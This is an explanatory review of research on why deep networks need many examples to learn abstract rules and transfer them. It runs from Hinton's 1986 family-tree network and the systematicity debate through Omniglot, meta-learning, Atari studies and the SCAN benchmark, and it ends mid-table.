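# Why deep networks struggle to learn abstract structure from few examples and to transfer it across tasks

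## The problem and its first tests, 1986 to 2001

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. It learns a task from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units. Such networks underlie most present-day artificial intelligence. For most of their history, they needed a great many examples to learn an abstract rule, and a rule learned in one task often didn't help them in another. People find both kinds of learning easy. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about why networks struggle. Some have blamed a shortage of data and computing power, others the way networks learn. By December 2026, AI systems had mastered several of the puzzles that critics once cited as proof of the failure, so parts of the dispute are over. The early tests remain useful because their networks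 were small enough for researchers to examine each weight.

### How a network learns, and some terms

Each unit in a network has an activity, which is a number. The input units take their activity from the data. For example, one unit might stand for one word, with activity 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Every unit further up multiplies the activity of each unit below it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results, and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The output units at the top give the answer. The weights start as small random numbers, so the first answers are useless. Training compares each answer with the correct one and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the error. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for finding that direction, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the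 layers.

Abstract structure means a rule or relation that holds across many surface forms, such as "the third item repeats the first". A learner that has found the rule should generalise, that is, perform correctly on cases not in its training data. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and researchers still measure a wide gap in it between people and today's models. Transfer is the effect of training on one task on learning or performance in another. A representation is the pattern of activity inside a learner that stands for an input or a concept. Every learner also has an inductive bias, chosen or not, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data.

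In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), a long-standing critic of neural networks, invents the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 and under 21. After reading this one definition, people can say which of their friends have a schmister and infer that their own parents probably no longer do. Marcus objected that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions. That objection no longer holds for language models, but the contrast between a person who needs one definition and a network that needs thousands of labelled examples describes fairly well the problem the first experiments faced.

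### Hinton's family trees

Researchers had already shown networks generalising sensibly, but they had chosen similar activity patterns for similar concepts, which supplied part of the structure in advance. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) removed that help to test whether a network could discover abstract structure that nobody had built into its inputs.

Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, drew two family trees, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. With twelve relationship terms, such as father, wife and aunt, the two trees yield 104 facts. Hinton's network received a person and a relationship and had to switch on the output unit for each person who fit. Given "Colin" and "aunt", it had to switch on two units, because Colin has two aunts.

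Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the input carried no information about who resembled whom. The 24 person units fed into a group of six units, and the relationship units fed into another six. Above these were a layer of 12 units, a layer of six, and the 24 output units. The network could form its own description of each person in the narrow layers.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and held back four. After 1,500 sweeps through the 100 facts, the network answered every training question correctly. Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random starting weights. One network got all four unseen facts right, and the other got three. A learner that relied on simple association would have favoured wrong answers, because during training the person named in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one. The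 networks' success on the unseen facts is a small case of systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts by the rule that governs the old ones.

The weights into the six person units show how the network did this. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the input. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar representations, and much of what the network learned about one tree could apply to the other. As a side effect, the network also had a slight tendency in all four test cases to activate the corresponding person in the wrong family.

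No unit encoded the sex of the person in the question. Hinton argued that this information would have been redundant, because each of the twelve relationship terms already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman whoever's aunt she is). One of the six relationship units did specialise in the sex of the answer. The network formed the categories that reduced its error on these questions, and they match human categories only where answering the questions requires it.

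Seven correct answers out of eight is weak evidence, and the network had seen 96 per cent of all the facts in training. The people in the test questions had also appeared in other training facts. Hinton expected the network to make sensible guesses about Jane, a person new to the family, only once it had learned enough about her to place her, for instance, in the older generation.

### The argument from systematicity

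Two years later, in 1988, came an objection that better test scores alone would not have answered. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind cannot, at the level of thought, be a network of the kind Hinton and others were building. ("Connectionism" is the programme of explaining thought by such networks.)

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who has only memorised a phrase book, by contrast, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. For people who really know a language, the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They explained it by arguing that sentences have parts, and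 that each part makes roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. Since thoughts are systematic too, they argued, thoughts must also have parts, and the thought that John loves the girl must have the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John. They extended this to animals, betting that a creature able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

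An older argument from linguistics had reached the same conclusion from the premise that people can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences, which connectionists rejected. The newer argument relies only on the observation about John and the girl, which is much harder to deny.

A machine that stores and rearranges symbols is systematic by construction. But in a network, what one unit stands for places no constraint on what the others stand for, so a network might represent one of the two thoughts and lack the other. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, has one set of units for the person asked about and a separate set for the person given as the answer, so Colin is represented by entirely different units in the two roles. Hinton had seen the problem and asked how anyone is to know that the John who hit Mary has anything to do with the John whom Mary divorced. He proposed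 adding a mechanism to translate both into one standard representation, but the family-tree network did not include one. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this the central problem. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are separate primitive features, they wrote, the two are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle".

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one could build a network with both of a pair of related abilities. They objected that one could just as well build a network with only one of the two, so the architecture does not explain why human minds always have both. The philosophical paper *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists: either the network fails to explain systematicity, or it succeeds by implementing a symbol system and so offers no alternative to one.

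Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument assumes networks lack structured representations, even though connectionists had made numerous attempts to build them in. This is a fair reply to the claim about what networks can contain, but it leaves open what ordinary training will produce in a network that wasn't designed to have such representations. Experiments can address that question, unlike the dispute over explanation.

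### Seven-month-olds and "ga ti ga"

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published an experiment with infants that became the standard example. Sixteen seven-month-olds listened for about two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" from a speech synthesiser. Half heard sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the other half heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". Each group heard sixteen different sentences, three times each. The infants then heard test sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Some kept the familiar pattern and others broke it.

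Infants cannot report what they have noticed, so the experimenters measured how long they looked. A light flashed to one side of the infant, and a speaker beside it repeated a test sentence until the infant looked away or fifteen seconds had passed. Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern, and the average looking time was 9.0 seconds for those sentences and 6.3 seconds for sentences that followed it. Every test syllable was new, so the infants could not have told the sentences apart by knowing which syllables tend to follow which.

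Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the first experiment, some training sentences shared a sequence of sound features with the test sentences (a voiced consonant, then an unvoiced one, then a voiced one), so the second used syllables for which such sequences gave no clue. The result was much the same, and infants looked for 7.35 seconds on average when the pattern was unfamiliar and 5.6 seconds when it was familiar. Infants could also have told ABB from ABA by noticing whether any syllable came twice in a row. The third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled syllable, and all sixteen infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", from very little input.

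The result has not replicated well. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with its original syllables on 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds at consistent sentences and 6.60 at inconsistent ones, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no effect. The syllables were synthetic English and most of the infants were growing up with Dutch, which may have mattered. But *ManyBabies 3*, a 2025 study in which 30 laboratories tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old, used a variant of the procedure and also found no effect, with 30 of its 31 samples showing no sign of rule learning. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and again found no effect.

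However, an earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 experiments, which Geambașu and colleagues discuss, did find an overall effect, along with signs that unsuccessful experiments had tended to go unpublished. A null result in a looking-time study is also hard to interpret, since an infant may notice a pattern and still not look any longer. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) concluded from a decade of such collaborations that testing more babies does not fix every weakness of the methods. On balance, the claim that seven-month-olds reliably learn this rule in two minutes now looks doubtful, although Marcus was still citing it in 2018 as evidence of what people can do and networks cannot. The challenge to networks does not depend on the infant results, because any adult reader can see that "wo fe wo" follows the same pattern as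 "ga ti ga", and a learning theory has to account for that.

### Why the rule does not reach a new syllable

Marcus and colleagues also tested a simple recurrent network on the task. This kind of network receives a sequence one item at a time and feeds its previous internal activity back in as a form of memory. They gave it one input unit and one output unit for each syllable and trained it to predict the next syllable. It learned to predict the syllables in its training sentences but failed on new syllables.

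The way the weights change accounts for the failure. In the notation of Hinton, training changes the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* by

Δwⱼᵢ = −ε · (∂E/∂xⱼ) · yᵢ

Here *E* is the network's error, *xⱼ* is the total input to unit *j*, *yᵢ* is the activity of unit *i*, and *ε* is a small constant that sets the size of the step. The change is proportional to the activity of the sending unit. Suppose the syllable "wo" never occurs in training. Its input unit then has activity 0 in every example, so the product on the right is always 0 and the weights that lead out of the unit stay at their random starting values. (Hinton also shrank every weight slightly after each step, which would pull the unused weights towards zero in the same way under any rule.) When the network receives "wo fe", the input produces an arbitrary pattern inside it, and "wo" has no connection to anything the network has learned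 about a first syllable that returns in third place.

The situation is worse on the output side. The output unit for "wo" ought to be off in every training example, so its error is simply its own activity *yⱼ*. Putting this into Hinton's equations gives ∂E/∂xⱼ = yⱼ²(1 − yⱼ), which is always positive. Each step therefore lowers the weight to the "wo" unit from every active unit in the layer below. The network learns that "wo" never comes next, a reasonable conclusion given that it never does in the training sentences.

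Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, demonstrated both effects with pictures. Their network had to name the shape, size and colour of a single figure on a grid of eight by eight pixels. When they trained it with figures in only one half of the grid, it became perfect in that half but stayed at chance in the other, where the input units had never been active. In another experiment, they left one of the nine shapes out of training. Within 50,000 trials, the network's accuracy at naming that shape had fallen to zero, which is below chance, yet it named the colour and size of figures with that shape perfectly. In both experiments, the network generalised only where the relevant units had taken part in training.

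The limit therefore comes from the learning procedure combined with how the designer encodes the input and connects the units. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when Marcus wrote in 2018, is wired to treat all positions alike, so a circle in one corner counts as the same thing as a circle in another. Such a network can handle the empty half of the grid because a person built in this inductive bias, but the bias does not help with syllables.

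### Two rules that fit the same sentences

In the first infant experiment, each of the sixteen ABA sentences began with one of only four syllables, "ga", "li", "ni" or "ta". A learner might infer the rule that the third syllable repeats the first, or it might just learn that sentences starting with "ga" end with "ga", those starting with "li" end with "li", and likewise for "ni" and "ta".

| First two syllables | "Repeat the first" predicts | The list of four predicts |
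|---|---|---|
| ga ti | ga | ga |
| li na | li | li |
| ta gi | ta | ta |
| wo fe | wo | nothing in particular |

The two rules agree on every sentence in the training set but make different predictions for "wo". A thousand more sentences from the same syllables would not separate them. More opening syllables would lengthen the list, but it would always leave out some unheard syllable. A learner that settles on the list will still score perfectly on the training sentences, so the choice between the rules depends on the learner's inductive bias. People tend towards repetition, while a network with one unit per syllable has nothing that would lead it to generalize beyond the list.

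Hinton had run into this problem in 1986. He wanted to say that the 100 training facts implicitly contained the information about how to generalise and that the network had extracted it. But he wrote that this claim would require a general theory of how anyone ought to generalise from examples, and he knew of none. He could only point out that the network's guesses agreed with the structure that people see in a family tree. Marcus makes a related distinction between interpolation, which fills in between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond the space they cover. Hinton's four test facts required interpolation, while "wo fe wo" requires extrapolation. It would now be considered part of an out-of-distribution test, one whose cases differ systematically from the training data.

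### What the replies concede

One way around this problem is to represent each syllable by its sound features (voiced or unvoiced, for example), with a separate unit for each feature. Then "wo" switches on units that "ga" and "li" have already trained, so what the network learned about old syllables carries over to new ones. The colours and sizes in the experiment by Huang and colleagues carried over to an unseen shape for much the same reason. But the rule still carries over only as far as the shared features do. In the second infant experiment, every training syllable was voiced while the test syllables differed from each other in voicing, so a network that used features would have had no examples from which to learn how voicing behaves in the pattern. Choosing the features also means that the experimenter again decides which inputs resemble each other, and Hinton had tried to do without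 that help.

The other replies give the network more experience. Dienes, Altmann and Gao, in *Mapping across domains without feedback*, started from the finding that people who have learned an artificial grammar from one kind of material, such as sequences of tones, can apply it to another, such as sequences of letters. They built a version of the simple recurrent network that also does this, without feedback on its judgements about the new material. Altmann and Dienes (1999) then used the model in the dispute over the infants. It is a counterexample to the claim that no such network can carry a pattern over to new elements. But the network needs sequences in the new material to work out how the new elements correspond to the old ones. Marcus and colleagues had objected to an earlier version because it relied on acceptable sentences in the second vocabulary, and their infants had received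 none before the test.

Seidenberg and Elman pointed out that a seven-month-old has been listening to speech for months, whereas Marcus's network began with random weights. They therefore first trained their network on a stream of syllables to signal whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and it then extended the pattern to new syllables. Giving the network prior experience is reasonable, but whoever supplies the answers "same" and "different" is already applying the relation on which the ABA and ABB rules are built. The simulation shows that a network can use sameness after being taught it, but doesn't explain where an infant would get such training.

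In 2013 work summarised by Huang and colleagues, Jon Willits argued instead that the recurrent network does learn the rule. In his account, the weights that carry its memory from one step to the next encode the alternation of A and B, but the rule does not show in the output because units that were never correct during training are strongly inhibited. Willits tested this by giving the trained network a little practice on the new syllables. It learned sentences that followed the old rule much faster than sentences that broke it. Both kinds of sentence used new syllables and came after the same earlier training, so the difference must come from something the network had retained about the pattern.

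Huang and colleagues found a similar reduction in training in their picture task. Some of the networks that had first trained on one half of the grid mastered the shape names in the other half within 100,000 further trials, while networks that started from scratch needed at least 600,000. This is weaker evidence for an abstract rule than the syllable result, because the earlier training had already tuned the connections between the internal units and the names, which would speed up learning whether or not the network had any general notion of a shape. Both Willits and Huang and colleagues concede the point that Marcus pressed hardest, that there was no immediate transfer. They attribute this to the networks having no way to attach a new item to an existing representation, so that each new syllable or position requires another round of training.

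## One-shot learning and the reuse of learned features, 2011 to 2019

The networks in the dispute over "ga ti ga" had no existing representation to which they could attach a new syllable. Large labelled datasets changed that, at least for pictures. The best known, ImageNet, had 1,281,167 training photographs for its 2012 competition, sorted into 1,000 classes such as tabby cat, volcano and pizza. A deep convolutional network won. By 2015 deep networks had also matched or beaten people at many Atari video games through reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. In both cases the networks learned their visual features from the training data, and nobody had to choose them by hand.

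The networks needed a great deal of data. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained one network design on smaller and smaller portions of ImageNet. With up to 1,300 photographs per class, the network's first guess was right for 55 per cent of new photographs. With 500 per class the figure was 48 per cent, and with 250 it was 38 per cent. With 100 per class, training broke down and the network did no better than chance, which is one in a thousand. The team had chosen the training settings for the full dataset, so a more careful procedure might have done better.

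Networks needed far more examples of each category than people do, and they adapted poorly when the task changed. Critics focused on these two shortfalls, using handwritten characters to measure the first and video games to measure both.

### Omniglot

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people and machines on one-shot learning, which is learning a new category from a single example. Few-shot learning allows a handful of examples. Its dataset, Omniglot, dates from 2011 and holds 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and Greek. Twenty people drew each character, and the dataset includes their pen movements as well as the finished images.

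In the one-shot task, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, and might have done better with more time and a reward for accuracy. The programs first trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets. An ordinary convolutional network then had an error rate of 13.5 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same thing, and 3.3 per cent for Bayesian Program Learning, a model by Lake and colleagues.

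Their model treats a character as a small program for drawing it. To invent a character, it first picks a number of strokes, then a number of shorter pen movements for each stroke. It takes these movements from a library, with each choice depending on the one before, and sets their size and exact shape. Finally it decides where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of it. To draw the character once, the model runs the program with some wobble in the pen, shifts or stretches the result a little, and lays down ink. In symbols, if ψ is the character, θ one act of drawing it and *I* the resulting image, then for *M* drawings

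P(ψ, θ⁽¹⁾…θ⁽ᴹ⁾, I⁽¹⁾…I⁽ᴹ⁾) = P(ψ) · ∏ₘ P(I⁽ᵐ⁾ | θ⁽ᵐ⁾) · P(θ⁽ᵐ⁾ | ψ)

Recognition runs this process backwards. Given one image, the model searches for the strokes most likely to have produced it and keeps the five best programs. It then refits those programs to each of the 20 candidates and picks the candidate they fit best. When Lake and colleagues restricted the model to a single stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0 per cent, about the same as the convolutional network's. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from building characters out of parts.

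The same program can also draw new versions of a character. Judges who saw nine versions drawn by people beside nine drawn by the program correctly identified the program's set 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the model learned from recordings of pen movements while the networks trained only on images. Its designers had also built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. The model's success is good evidence that one example is enough with the right inductive bias, but it doesn't show whether a network could learn such a bias by itself. Several groups soon took up that question.

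### Learning to compare

Researchers turned to meta-learning, which trains a learner on many related tasks so that it picks up a new task of the same kind quickly. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) split training into short episodes. Each episode draws a few classes at random, say five, and gives the network one or a few labelled examples of each. The network must then classify further images from those classes, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The next episode uses different classes. Memorising any particular class helps very little, so training favours representations in which images of the same class lie close together, whatever the class is.

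At test time a matching network changes no weights. It converts each labelled example *xᵢ* and the new image *x* into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are, and lets the examples vote for their labels *yᵢ* in proportion to a similarity weight *a*:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) · yᵢ

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) simplified the method by averaging the lists of numbers for each class into a "prototype" and comparing the new image only with the prototypes. The probability that the image belongs to class *k* is exp(−*dₖ²*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes, where *dₖ* is the distance from the image's list of numbers to the prototype of class *k*.

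Suppose the network maps each image to two numbers (Snell and colleagues used 64 for Omniglot). It is given two examples of each of three new characters, and it maps the image to be classified to (3, 2).

| Character | Two examples | Prototype | Squared distance from (3, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 95% |
| B | (3, 5) and (5, 3) | (4, 4) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5% |
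| C | (6, 1) and (6, 3) | (6, 2) | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0.1% |

The network answers A. All the difficult learning happened earlier, when training determined where the network places images. A new character doesn't need its own output unit, so it avoids the problem of the syllable "wo", whose unit had learned only to stay off. The character is also made of lines and curves that the network already learned to represent from earlier characters.

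The method is limited by that earlier training. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 random classes from ImageNet, trained on the rest, and tested one-shot choices among five of the missing classes. Accuracy was 93.2 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for features from an ordinary classifier. When they instead removed all 118 breeds of dog, accuracy on dogs was 58.8 per cent, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 59.8. They suggested that the training episodes had mixed very different classes, whereas the test required fine distinctions among similar ones.

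### Learning a better starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary training and looked for better initial weights. Their method, MAML, has two loops. The inner loop takes the current starting weights θ and adapts them to one task *i* with a small step α that reduces the error *Lᵢ* on a few examples:

θᵢ′ = θ − α · ∇Lᵢ(θ)

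The outer loop then checks how well the adapted weights θᵢ′ do on other examples from the same task. It adjusts the starting weights, with step size β, so that the adapted weights would have done better across a batch of tasks:

θ ← θ − β · ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the network can learn to perform each of many tasks well in a few gradient steps, even if it performs none of them well at the start.

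Finn and colleagues first tried this on sine waves of varying height and phase. After training on many waves, the network could fit a new one from five points. Even when all five points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the other half fairly well, so it had learned something about the shape that all the waves share. A network simply trained on all the waves together could not do this, because different waves have different values at the same input. But the new waves came from the same ranges of height and phase as the training waves, so this was interpolation in Marcus's sense.

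When choosing among 20 Omniglot characters from one example of each, MAML reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, prototypical networks 96.0 and matching networks 93.8. The methods were much less accurate on photographs. On miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, prototypical networks reached 49.4 per cent and MAML 48.7 when choosing among five classes from one example of each. Random guessing would give 20 per cent.

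### The 2019 progress report

These Omniglot scores, which look close to human, come from an easier version of the test. Researchers had started choosing the 20 characters from different alphabets, whose styles often differ. They had also rotated each character to create extra classes, so the networks trained on 4,800 classes instead of 964. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, therefore ran prototypical networks on the original task. They also tested the networks after training on only five alphabets, which is closer to what most people know when they meet a new script.

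| Errors on the original one-shot task | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

On the original task, prototypical networks did no better than the ordinary network from 2015, and they did worse when trained on five alphabets. Practice at one-shot problems seems to help only when there are enough different characters to practise on. When training included the rotated characters, the error of prototypical networks on the within-alphabet test fell to 6.0 per cent. Another network, which compares two images through a series of glimpses, reached 1.5 per cent, below the human figure, after training on rotated and randomly distorted characters. By 2019, networks could match people at telling new characters apart if given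 much more varied training, but they still needed more examples than people did once the training alphabets are counted.

Lake and colleagues thought recognition had received too much attention. Their challenge had five parts: recognising a character, drawing new examples of it, working out its strokes, inventing characters in the style of an alphabet, and inventing characters freely. No new system had attempted all five. Networks that could draw new examples varied them too much or too little, often with poorly formed strokes, and Lake and colleagues doubted that these drawings would fool human judges. They wanted later systems to make more use of parts and causes, for instance by learning from the pen recordings. Their own model had no explicit representation of symmetry, parallel lines, or optional strokes such as the bar through a 7.

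### Which layers carry over

Prototypes and MAML both depend on features that stay useful for new classes. Yosinski and colleagues had measured how well the features in each layer transfer. They split the ImageNet classes at random into halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on A. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the copied layers are general, the new network should do as well as one trained on B from the start.

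The first two layers transferred almost perfectly from task A to task B. In nearly every network trained on photographs, the first layer detects edges and patches of colour, which are useful for any subject. Performance fell from the third layer upwards, partly because the features were specific to A. Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers from a network trained on B and retrained the rest on B, so the task stayed the same. Accuracy still dropped, particularly around layers four and five, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and retraining the upper layers alone did not restore that arrangement. In layers six and seven this effect faded, and most of the loss came from features that suited the old classes.

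The loss in accuracy also depended on how different the tasks were. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points between random halves of ImageNet, but by 25 points between man-made objects and natural ones. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers continue learning, the networks ended up about 1.6 points better on average than those trained on B alone, even after long retraining. Transfer was therefore useful, but what transferred was visual features, both tasks consisted of naming things in photographs, and the new task came with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

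MAML was meant to speed up learning, and its name suggests that the network adapts itself to each task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*. They trained networks with MAML on miniImageNet, then froze every layer except the last during adaptation to new tasks. The last layer has to change because the same output unit may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. Freezing the other layers lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation on a scale where 1 means identical. The lower layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5.

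The network was therefore learning almost nothing new about the images in a new task. It was reusing features from earlier training and relabelling them, much as a prototypical network does. That works when new tasks resemble the old ones, but it may work less well when they don't. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a MAML variant from work on rapid learning, beats MAML when the test images come from a different dataset.

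### People and networks at video games

The same two shortfalls appear together in games. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recruited people online to play an unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. The study compared their scores with those of a deep reinforcement learning network that had played for 46, 115 and 920 hours. Tsividis and colleagues chose two games in which people outscore the fully trained network (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which the network outscores people (Amidar and Stargunner).

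In all four games, people passed the network's 46-hour and 115-hour scores within a few minutes. In Frostbite and Venture they also passed its 920-hour score. In every game but Amidar, they reached the level of a professional game tester within the 15 minutes. The human curves plot each player's best score so far, which can only rise, so they somewhat overstate human performance. Tsividis and colleagues called the comparison with the early network scores unfair, since a person starts with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how fast people and the network improved from the same score. This comparison is better, but people still have a lifetime of other experience that the network lacks.

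To find out which experience mattered, they changed the conditions in Frostbite, where the player hops across ice floes, builds an igloo and deals with fish and birds. Average scores in the first attempt were:

| Condition | First-attempt score |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 |
| Animals blurred beyond recognition | 417 |
| After reading the instruction manual | 1,848 |
| After watching another player for under 90 seconds | 1,144 |

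Blurring made no significant difference, so knowing what a bird is apparently doesn't help much, although the water, ice and igloos stayed recognisable. Tsividis and colleagues concluded that people use more general expectations, such as that the world contains objects with stable properties, and quickly build a theory of how the game works. The manual fits this account well, because it describes the rules without showing any moves to copy. When other experimenters removed more general cues from a game, such as the visual consistency of its objects, the time people needed rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20.

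Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, studied transfer in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They altered the game, for example by moving the paddle or adding a wall, and tested programs on the altered levels without further practice. Such changes hardly trouble a person who has learned that balls bounce off solid things. Their own program, the Schema Network, learns rules about how objects affect each other and reasons backwards from the goal to the actions that would achieve it. It learned faster and transferred better than both a standard deep reinforcement learning method and a network designed to carry features from task to task. In *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), Vicarious asked how far record scores show that a program understands a game as people do. For Breakout, high scores seem to have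 been weak evidence of this. The Schema Network, though, represents the game as objects from the outset, so a large part of the problem was already solved for it. In 2026, interactive puzzle games revived this kind of comparison between people and machines.

### Should the knowledge be built in?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman argued that people start with early-developing knowledge of objects, physical events and other people's goals, which they called "start-up software". On their account, people also build new concepts from parts, look for causes, and use what they have already learned to learn new things faster. This would explain why a person can learn in minutes what took a network 900 hours. It would also explain a flexibility that high scores do not measure. Someone who has learned to win a game can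 immediately try to lose it, or teach it to a friend, whereas a network trained to win has to start training again. If they are right, more data of the same kind would not close the gap between networks and people.

Lake and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their assumptions about parts and causes were controversial, and cited three critical commentaries. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues accepted most of the ingredients but wanted machines to build their own models of the world with little help from engineers. Steven Hansen and colleagues asked for prior knowledge "without building it in". Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus made the opposite criticism, that causal models of this kind were "just a start".

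The practical objection to building knowledge into a model is that someone has to do it again for each new domain. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing agent that plans with an explicit theory of the game. A review in the newsletter issue *Building AIs that learn and think like people* objected that much of the agent's knowledge is hard-coded, and that its developers tuned it to their own games and ran it on none of the existing benchmarks. The review put the Omniglot model in the same class. That model's assumption that images are made of strokes works very well for handwriting but doesn't help with photographs of dogs.

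Andrew Lampinen, a co-author of the Hansen commentary, later argued in *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* that the fault lies in how researchers train networks rather than in the networks themselves. People have practised learning new things for years, while a typical network practises one task, so he proposed training networks on learning itself, an approach called meta-learning. The Omniglot results only partly support this, because meta-learning helped most when the new tasks closely resembled the old ones and there were many training characters. From 2019, researchers tested the idea on harder tasks generated from rules.

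Lampinen also has evidence that a network's training environment affects how well it generalises. In a 2020 experiment, he and his colleagues trained networks on instructions such as "get the red horse" and tested them on combinations of colour and shape that had never occurred in training, such as a purple horse. A network that only chose between two objects in a still picture did better than chance but made errors. A network that walked to the object in a simulated world got every new combination right, so it generalised systematically without a built-in rule for combining colours with shapes. Lampinen did not claim to know all the reasons. Part of the walking network's advantage may be more varied data per instruction, since it saw each object from many angles and had longer to decide.

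Lampinen's last point was about scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could do some arithmetic, translate and write computer code when given a suitable prompt. Nobody had designed it for these tasks, which counts against the view that flexibility requires specially built machinery. But he also noted that GPT-3 had read far more language than any person could encounter, so its flexibility did not come from learning from as little data as people do.

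## Tests that hold out a rule or a relation, 2017 to 2023

When a model has been trained on as much text as GPT-3, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a rule or its training data contained something very similar. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenters write the rule, generate the cases it covers and decide which ones to keep out of training. Researchers built a number of these tasks from 2017 onward.

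In an ordinary split, researchers hold out cases at random. In a systematic split, they hold out every case with a certain feature, such as every command that combines "jump" with another word. The same rule covers the training and test cases, so a network that has learned it should do well on both splits. A network that passes the random test but fails the systematic one has learned something else that fits its training data. Often this is a shortcut, a statistical cue that lets the network answer the random test correctly without the intended rule.

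A network may score low because its design, or architecture, is unsuited to the rule, because it was trained poorly, or because the test is unfair, and the score alone does not show which. The best evidence usually came later, when somebody found a change that raised the score. For example, if the same design succeeds after different training, the design was not the obstacle.

### Commands and actions

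Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the recurrent networks that then dominated machine translation on Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English with the action sequences that carry them out. The commands use 13 words, and the sequences use six actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
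| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

In each pair of networks, one read the command word by word and condensed it into a list of numbers, and the other turned that list into actions, one at a time. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 variants five times on every split.

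| Split | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
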